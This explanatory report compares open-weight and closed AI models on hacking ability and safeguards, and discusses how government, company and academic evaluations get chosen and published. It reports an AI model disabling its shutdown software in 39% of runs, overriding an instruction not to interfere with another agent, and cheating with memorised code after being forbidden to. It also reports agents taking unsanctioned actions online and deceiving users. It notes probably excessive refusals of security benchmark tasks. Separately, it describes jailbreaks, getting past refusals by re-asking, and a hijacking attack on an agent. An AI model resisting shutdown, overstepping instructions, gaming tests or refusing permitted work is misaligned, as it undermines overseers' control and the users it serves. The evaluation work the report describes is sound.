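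CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and gave it 800 points, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

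AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. Its 70 shorter tasks range from ones that a technically trained novice could do to ones that need a decade of experience. A longer test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The two institutes' estimates are:

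| Test | Delay of GLM-5.2 | Delay of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | About 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) | About 8 months (level with GPT-5) |
| CAISI, hacking only | About 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) | No separate estimate |
| AISI, shorter hacking tasks | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) | 5 months (level with Opus 4.5) |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Just under 7 months (level with Opus 4.5) | More than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

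AISI summarises its findings as a delay of 4 to 7 months. That range excludes DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones, a simulation in which DeepSeek scored below a model that was seven months older and not the best at hacking even when new. AISI gives this simulation less weight because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model with the necessary hacking skills can also stall because it plans poorly over a long attack.

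Both institutes place GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, and they used different tasks, which makes the result more credible. It is less certain that the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing. AISI says that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, but this estimate comes from unpublished internal tests, and AISI does not name the models or give their scores. For 2026 it chose two models because they were candidates to lead the open-weight field. If the 2025 group included weaker models, part of the narrowing would come from how the models were selected.

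Measuring the gap in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched a model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in April with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. AISI cautions that the short delay measured against February's models does not predict how soon open-weight models will match April's.

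AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the maximum ability of open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune the prompts or tools to each model. Safeguards hardly affected these tests. DeepSeek sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a program functions from its compiled code, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

The scores may also understate the danger because they don't account for price. AISI let every model process the same amount of text in The Last Ones, 100 million tokens per run. At advertised prices, this cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. Repeated runs help only if failure is partly a matter of luck, but in that case an attacker with a fixed sum of money could do better with a cheap model than the scores suggest.

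### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

An open-weight developer can offer its model as a service before it releases the weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only a selection of hacking tests, a limit the institutes attribute to the way the model was hosted. TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* reported that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

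Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is control over what code the target runs, which Kimi never achieved on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which until then only a few closed models had done. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. The institutes again switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

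The 24% for GLM-5.2 differs from the 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment from the same month, and neither publication explains why. Both describe the same 41 flaws, so a different task list is an unlikely cause. Chance could account for some of the difference. The earlier score has a margin of 0.9 points, and if the later score has a similar margin, the two differ by about two standard errors. The institutes may also have used different settings or different software for relaying the model's commands.

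The discrepancy is small, but it affects comparisons between publications. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points if both scores come from the joint test, and by almost 11 if GLM-5.2's score comes from the earlier assessment. Its gap with Opus 4.8, which scored 38.1, is uncertain for the same reason. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is also less certain than the estimates for other models, because it is based only on ExploitBench.

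### An American open-weight model for comparison

The models in the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 comparisons differ in nationality as well as openness. CAISI's earlier work allows a partial separation, because it included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI tabulated the scores of gpt-oss beside those of the DeepSeek models from its first large study. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 is in the same table, so one can compare two models from a single company:

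| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed, American) | gpt-oss (open-weight, American) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

In hacking, gpt-oss scored much closer to DeepSeek than to GPT-5, and in the other subjects it scored below DeepSeek. Since gpt-oss is also American, the difference between American and Chinese developers looks like a weak explanation for the whole gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Openness did not necessarily cause the gap either, since a company can choose to publish a smaller model and keep its best one private. Kimi K2 Thinking, the newest open-weight model in the comparison, beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench with 50.5 but trailed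 it on Cybench with 40.0, so the ranking of open-weight models by country varies even between two hacking benchmarks.

The same separation is harder to make for safeguards because NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the official summary of the September 2025 study, combines the results for American models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. The four American models in the study were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, but the summary does not give separate security results for each.

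If the 8% is a simple average over all four models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. That would be far below DeepSeek's 94%, and would suggest that DeepSeek's poor result had more to do with its safety training than with its weights being public. However, the reference group for this test may have left out gpt-oss, in which case the 32% limit would not apply.

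GLM-5.2, also a Chinese open-weight model, offers some support for the same conclusion. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests even after a jailbreak. The requests differed from those in the DeepSeek study, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large. A developer can train an open-weight model to resist malicious prompts.

### Objections to the DeepSeek evaluations

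The sharpest criticism is of the 2025 study, which Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls a political attack presented as science. Hartford has a stake in the question because he makes models with their refusals removed, but several of his objections apply to government comparisons in general and can be tested against the later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

One complaint is that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce. Secrecy has a purpose, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. In the V4 Pro evaluation, however, the private tests matter a great deal to the result. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Opus 4.6, while CAISI placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The scores of the two models were:

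| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32%, partly estimated | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74% | 72% |
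| Three mathematics contests | Yes | 96–97% | 92–95% |

DeepSeek was ahead on four of the seven public benchmarks, counting the mathematics contests separately. It was far behind on both private benchmarks and on the hacking puzzles, where CAISI tested only some of the tasks and estimated the full score statistically. This pattern could arise because test questions leaked into DeepSeek's training data. It could also arise because DeepSeek is weaker at the kinds of work in the private tests, as the mathematics contests are too easy to separate models that score above 90%. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to the private questions.

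CAISI has a partial reply. It chose all its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, so a faulty installation is unlikely. Only one of the two private tests is CAISI's own, and the other comes from the ARC Prize Foundation. But choosing the tests in advance doesn't make them representative. The overall score gives equal weight to five subjects, one of which is abstract puzzles, and different weights would give a different estimate of the delay.

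The choice of comparison models also affects the results, most obviously on cost. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it. AISI compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, and found that DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's choice suits a buyer looking for the best bargain, but it makes DeepSeek's price advantage look modest. AISI's comparison is more relevant to an attacker who would otherwise have to pay for a leading closed model.

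Hartford also says, incorrectly, that the 2025 study did not compare DeepSeek with other open models. It included gpt-oss, though it left out the Llama and Mistral models he names. His criticism does apply to the V4 Pro results, because all three American models in the table of scores are closed. The evaluation can measure how far DeepSeek trails them, but it cannot separate the effect of openness from the effect of the developer.

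In the press release for the 2025 study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST also reported how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Hartford objects that nobody tested the American models for American bias.

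Politics seem more likely to have influenced which models CAISI wrote about, and what officials said about the results, than the scores themselves. Hartford himself accepts that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, which he attributes to lower spending on safety training. CAISI has also published results favorable to DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

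### Which results become public

CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all focus on Chinese open-weight models and name closed American models only for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, CAISI reported that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, but left it out of the safeguards part of the study.

The only American models in the published score tables are from OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website in May 2026 without explanation.

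This selection follows partly from CAISI's instructions. NIST has since renamed the office, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's duties. The office is to assess the capabilities of both American and adversaries' systems, but the item on security vulnerabilities and foreign influence names only adversaries' systems. Another item covers national-security risks from commercial AI in general, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so the office can look for dangers in American models too. The list doesn't require the office to publish its findings.

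In June 2026 publication nearly stopped. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. CAISI was to continue testing models internally. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and another official on June 26 to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He praised its public work on Chinese models and on vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models. His letter also describes a June 2 executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

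CAISI nevertheless released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, and the joint Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. Both are Chinese open-weight models. The order may have been narrower than the press reported, or officials may have relaxed it. If the government continues to classify its tests of American closed models while publishing its tests of Chinese open-weight models, the published record will become more lopsided, even if officials examine both equally well.

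Serious findings about closed models do become public, sometimes through their developers. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. This finding is at least as alarming as many of the results for DeepSeek, but it concerns a particular product and does not include a failure rate to compare with DeepSeek's.

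AISI names American closed models when it publishes adverse findings about them. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its tests, as Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reported. AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The British government's public record on closed American models may therefore be more useful than the American government's.

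## Tests by nonprofits, security firms and academics with public access

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 without the access that lets government institutes switch off a closed model's filters. GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, meaning biological work that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

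SaferAI used GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, so it compared two products as customers get them. Z.ai could have added filters around the model, but any it had stopped none of these tasks. The result is therefore harder to dismiss than a comparison between downloaded weights and a product with safeguards.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it tends to accept technical exercises, which is how benchmark tasks are usually written. Some of Opus 4.7's refusals of such tasks were probably excessive, since a student practising on similar exercises would presumably be refused too.

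Plain requests are also a fairly easy test of a safeguard, and closed models differ greatly on harder tests. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a nonprofit's announcement of its own results, describes a search for attacks that work on most of the harmful requests in a category. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes this to mean that finding one would cost more than $14,200. If SaferAI had chosen Grok as its closed model, the contrast with GLM-5.2 might have been much weaker.

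SaferAI's test, which put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, is less informative about capability. Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks and didn't complete the run, so the hacking comparison with it has to rely on the tasks it attempted or on scores from elsewhere. Counting refusals as failures would make Opus look too weak, and using Anthropic's own scores would make the result no longer independent. An outsider with a customer account can therefore measure GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but mostly just the refusal rate of Opus 4.7.

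### Renting a model that anyone can download

SaferAI could have downloaded GLM-5.2 instead of calling Z.ai's service. Testers often don't download models, most likely because of cost. The download page for the compressed version, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 753 gigabytes, and the uncompressed weights take up twice that. The Nvidia H200, which the page lists as compatible, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights would fill more than five of them. Most of the models in CSET's survey were far smaller.

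Customers of a hosted service pay only for the text they process. AISI's long hacking simulation, for example, cost about $46 per run at GLM-5.2's advertised prices. An organisation that tests a model for only a few weeks has little reason to set up a server for it.

Fangcun AI, the Beijing group that ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also used the developer's public interface. In one test, the model was warned that it was about to be shut down. It disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs, but in only 2% when Fangcun had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, The Straits Times reported. This suggests that the model usually obeys such an instruction, but the 39% rate is the better estimate of what happens when a user doesn't mention shutdown. A fair comparison with a closed model would need exactly the same wording, since one instruction changed the rate about twentyfold.

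In a longer task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. Fangcun also found improvements over earlier DeepSeek V4 models, including in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that open-weight models give outsiders more opportunity for scrutiny than closed ones. He is right in general, but Fangcun's own study did not use that opportunity. Fangcun could have run the same 34 evaluations on a closed model through its public interface, as far as the terms of use allowed. For behavioural tests like these, differences in coverage between open and closed models come more from what testers choose to examine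 than from what they can access. Li also said the results did not show problems specific to DeepSeek. He expects demand for third-party evaluators to grow, so Fangcun has a commercial interest in presenting the problems as common to the industry.

When researchers test an open-weight model through a service, they are less certain what they tested, a weakness usually associated with closed models. Fangcun ran its tests from October 4 to October 25, but DeepSeek released the version named in the results on October 17. Some of the earlier runs presumably involved the older versions that Fangcun used for comparison.

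The choice of host can also change the results. SCRP (2026), a computing service at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, limited GLM-5.2 to 300,000 tokens of text at once because of a bug in the software that runs the model, while Z.ai advertises a limit of a million. A long hacking test on that service would have measured a limited version of GLM-5.2. SCRP's users could also choose between two levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off. The Israeli company A Security moved its DeepSeek runs to a fixed route because one provider often fell back from the route the company had requested, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

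Hosting faults usually lower a model's score, which makes open-weight models look less capable than they are. Testers can catch the larger faults by first reproducing the developer's published scores, as CAISI did on its own servers. Hosting faults affect safeguard tests less predictably, because one host may add a filter while another leaves out instructions the developer recommends. Closed models have fewer hosts, so these faults probably affect them less.

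### Security companies' tests and interests

The security company Irregular hosted GLM-5.2 itself. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes three sets of tests. Atomic Tasks are self-contained technical problems, CyScenarioBench consists of attacks with many dependent stages, and FrontierCyber requires open-ended research into flaws in real software. GLM-5.2 solved three Atomic Tasks that required several steps of exploitation. It solved nothing in the other two sets, although it often completed the early stages of an attack.

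Irregular considers GLM-5.2 roughly as capable at hacking overall as three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though less reliable. All three closed models did better on CyScenarioBench. Irregular gives considerable credit for partial progress, such as running code on a target without reaching the final objective, and GLM-5.2 would rank lower if only completed attacks counted. But the pattern agrees with AISI's results, in which GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than in a long simulated attack. It probably reflects a real weakness, since the two organisations used different tests.

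Its successor, GLM-5.3, did better in October 2026, completing 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once and refusing none, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result, 12 out of 12, for closed models.

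GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios and GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10, but the tests were not identical, so the scores are not directly comparable. If GPT-6 Astra's ten scenarios were among the same thirteen and it had failed the other three, it would still have completed 69%, compared with 23% for GLM-5.3. The choice of scenarios is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the number of attempts allowed could also matter. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, which suggests that it trailed closed models by roughly eight months on long attacks.

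Developers also include Irregular's tests in their own documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Irregular's hacking evaluations in its assessment of Beam, a new model. Irregular therefore has the usual incentive to stay on good terms with developers, though nothing in the GLM results suggests that this incentive affected those results.

The Beam report also shows how tests of open-weight models can affect later releases. Under its risk framework, a model can be rated "Limited" for hacking only if it does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. The report concludes that Beam's abilities are in line with theirs. An evaluator who overstated what existing open-weight models can do would therefore make it easier for a developer to rate a new model's added risk as limited.

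A Security's test, published on November 23, 2026, had the opposite result from Irregular's. It compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 with five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The company generated new web applications, each with 14 planted flaws and realistic defences. Each model powered the same system of four agents, which investigated the same 100 leads in three runs.

DeepSeek's open-weight model found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once over the three runs. The other closed models did no better than Gemini. In an application with 14 flaws, DeepSeek's lead over Gemini amounts to about one flaw (13 against 12). The test included no Anthropic model, and any refusals would have lowered the closed models' scores. The results show that cheap open-weight models can do this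 kind of work very well, but not that they are better than closed models at hacking in general.

The difference in cost was much larger. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3, at $10.49, was slightly more expensive than the cheapest closed model. These figures exclude the other parts of a full scan, and A Security based GLM-5.3's cost on official prices and the other models' costs on recorded spending. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned lead more often than any other model, on at least 4.5% of leads. This would be a problem for a company that had authorised a test of only some of its systems, but not for an attacker.

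A Security sells AI-based security services, so it has an interest in finding a cheap model to run them. Hacktron, another security company, openly acknowledges the same motive. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain that export controls or hidden restrictions can make a closed model unusable for defensive work without warning. They ran eight models in Hacktron's system and measured how many of 15 recently patched flaws in a web application each could rediscover. The open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones.

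Hacktron's explanation suggests that closed models' refusals to do security work could further distort the hazard record. Security companies respond by looking for open-weight replacements, testing them and publishing the results. Strict safeguards on closed models would then produce more evidence about the dangers of open-weight models, even if the open-weight models had not changed.

Software supplied by the tester can also change the ranking. Graphistry, a data-analysis company, found that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 hacking puzzles, the best result for an open-weight model and level with some closed ones. Claude Opus solved 35 inside Graphistry's own product, Louie.ai, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The difference could be due to the model, the product or both. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026),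 which mentions Graphistry's test and another by the security company Semgrep, says GLM-5.2 rivals Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent. That is a stronger claim than Irregular's results for long attacks would support.

Developers of closed models also test open-weight models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos, and that people could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards fairly easily. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think a cheaper rival is unsafe. Its finding that the two models were close in capability is more credible, because it had little commercial reason to exaggerate how close a competitor had come. Z.ai could not have run the same test on Mythos as an ordinary customer, because Anthropic restricts access to it.

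The comparisons vary widely:

| Tester | Task | Open-weight result | Closed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Long attacks with dependent stages | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a separate test |
| Anthropic | Writing working attacks on software flaws | GLM-5.3: 12% of attempts | Mythos: 14% of attempts |
| Graphistry | 59 hacking puzzles | GLM-5.2: 28 | Claude Opus with Graphistry's product: 35 |
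| A Security | Planted flaws in new web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |

Much of the variation fits Irregular's finding that open-weight models fall behind mainly on long sequences of dependent steps. A web application with planted flaws allows many short, separate successes, while a simulated network requires the model to complete each stage before starting the next. Open-weight models appear to have caught up if one looks only at A Security's result, but far behind if one looks only at Irregular's.

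Some companies test only open-weight models, as Cisco did in a 2025 study. Users can learn from such a study which weaknesses to guard against, but not whether a closed model would have done better. Cisco also sells security products, and The Next Web reports that the company has released its own open-weight models for finding flaws in code. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. Readers also can't use that count to compare Chinese and American models unless they know how many studies looked for such behaviour in each.

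### Epoch AI's Firefox exploits

Open-weight models can also become the default for demonstrating a danger that isn't specific to them. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI studied Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet been released to users. Its research collection *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

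Several reasons could explain the choice of GLM-5.3. Two weeks earlier, Epoch had ranked it the best open-weight model at hacking. A closed model might well have declined the work, as most did in CyberDualEval. Using an open-weight model also makes the result more urgent for Mozilla, Firefox's developer, because an attacker could use the same model without a company monitoring its use.

The study indicates that anyone with about $1,000 and some expertise may be able to use an open-weight model to attack Firefox users before they receive an available fix. But it doesn't show that open-weight models are unusually good at this. Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, so the strongest closed models of October 2026 could presumably have written the attacks too. If those models would have refused to do so for a customer, GLM-5.3 was more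 dangerous in practice despite being no more capable.

### Seventy-two models on one academic benchmark

Academic benchmarks that run many models through the same test avoid much of this selection. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tested each model as the controller of a simulated robot in a hospital room, giving it 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient somebody else's medication. The violation rate is the share of responses in which a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found at least one breach of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

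The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones. This gap is hard to interpret because size and release date were the main influences on safety among the open-weight models. Their sizes ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, and release dates across the whole study ranged from January 2024 to April 2026. These factors could produce a large gap even if openness had no effect. Suppose that every small model violated the principles 80% of the time and every large one 25% of the time, whether or not its weights were public. A study of 36 small and 10 large open-weight models and 26 large closed ones would have medians of 80% for the open-weight models and 25% for the closed ones.

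Researchers would normally correct for this by comparing models of the same size, but closed developers rarely publish their models' sizes. Researchers can instead compare models released around the same time, but this doesn't control for size. Openness, or the safety training that closed developers can afford, could therefore account for anywhere from a small part to most of the 49-point difference.

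The choice of open-weight models also affects the median. The study included 14 medical versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which appear to be among the 46. Medical training made no significant difference to safety overall, so these versions largely repeat the results of the general models they were built on. The other open-weight families came from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The study included none from Z.ai or Moonshot AI, whose models drew much attention from governments and security firms in 2026.

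The researchers wrote a harmless version of every harmful instruction to check whether a model was safe or simply refused everything. They also reviewed 45 of the judge's decisions by hand and found them broadly consistent with their own. However, OpenAI models wrote the original instructions and judged the responses, which might favour the OpenAI models being tested if they share the judge's idea of an acceptable answer. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the rates may not apply to models that normally reason before they act.

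In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. It too found large differences between models, and the open-weight ones did worst, according to Whitehead (2026) in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Public and private benchmarks

Most academic benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in training data. This makes the capability gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is only if open-weight developers train on such material more than closed developers do, or if it raises their models' scores more.

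A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, suggested that public benchmarks understate by almost half how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each benchmark, it measured how many months passed between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 45%, and an open-weight model doing the same. The best open-weight models were about 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

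CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported that its model performed roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard programming benchmarks. CAISI tested the model on its own new software-engineering benchmark, which could not have been in the training data, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can notice the change by comparing the two versions, which is much easier than discovering an unknown flaw. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of these it only supported a finding the model had already made. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly used memorised code even after Irregular had forbidden it.

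Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. Because memorisation can inflate scores for both kinds of model, the result for GLM-5.3 doesn't explain why the gap would be wider on private tests. The result is a better reason not to treat a high score on familiar code as evidence that a model can find new flaws.

Private benchmarks may also overstate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another hosting company that promises not to store data. If that company runs the model badly, the model's score falls. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open-weight ones on these benchmarks, so the first closed model to pass a given score is more likely to have done so partly by luck. This makes closed models seem to have reached that level earlier than they did. Some private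 questions may have reached developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and other testers send their questions through closed companies' services.

The public and private benchmarks also test different subjects. All three that the analysis classified as reasoning tests were private, so some of the extra delay may reflect open-weight models' weakness in reasoning. New material doesn't always favour closed models, either. A Security generated applications that no model could have seen, and its two open-weight models matched or beat all five closed ones. Hacktron found only a narrow gap using 15 fixes that were newer than every model's stated training cutoff. Public benchmarks probably understate the gap, but by less than the difference between 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months suggests.

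A single delay figure also combines very different tasks, so the delay on a specific dangerous task is more useful for judging hazards. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models were an average of four months behind from January 2026, while on its hacking index GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The delay was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged the leading American systems by around four months. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* scores GLM-5.2 at 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, close to 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.2 trailed both by much more at writing browser exploits.

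### Terms of use and account bans

Outsiders who test a closed service also have to follow its terms of use, which commonly forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. An operator may have trouble telling a researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests from an attacker, and can close the researcher's account mid-test. Even the risk of losing an account may lead researchers to choose milder tests or a different model, and the published record would not show those decisions.

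A researcher who runs downloaded weights can't lose access in this way, though the model's licence may restrict some uses. SaferAI and Fangcun tested through the developers' own services, so Z.ai or DeepSeek could have closed their accounts. The testers could then have switched to another host or run the weights themselves, whereas a researcher banned from Claude or GPT has far fewer alternatives.

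Advocates of a safe harbour want developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. If a developer promised only not to sue, it could still stop the work by closing a researcher's account. Protection from suspension is harder to offer, because a malicious user could claim to be doing research. If the developer decides who qualifies for protection, it gains influence over who tests its products. An independent body could decide instead, but it would have to persuade companies to accept its judgement.

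SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model refused tasks. A safe harbour protecting SaferAI from a ban would not have helped, because it needed a version of the model that attempts the tasks, and only Anthropic could supply one.

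## Tests that model developers arrange or permit

Developers sometimes give outsiders a version of a closed model that attempts dangerous tasks. Before launching GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI invited outside organisations to test how well the model could hack, plan laboratory work, deceive its overseers and work alone on long tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how the company arranges such tests and reprints parts of its contracts. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write that developers typically grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence when these assessments take place, what they cover and what becomes public.

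### From invitation to published report

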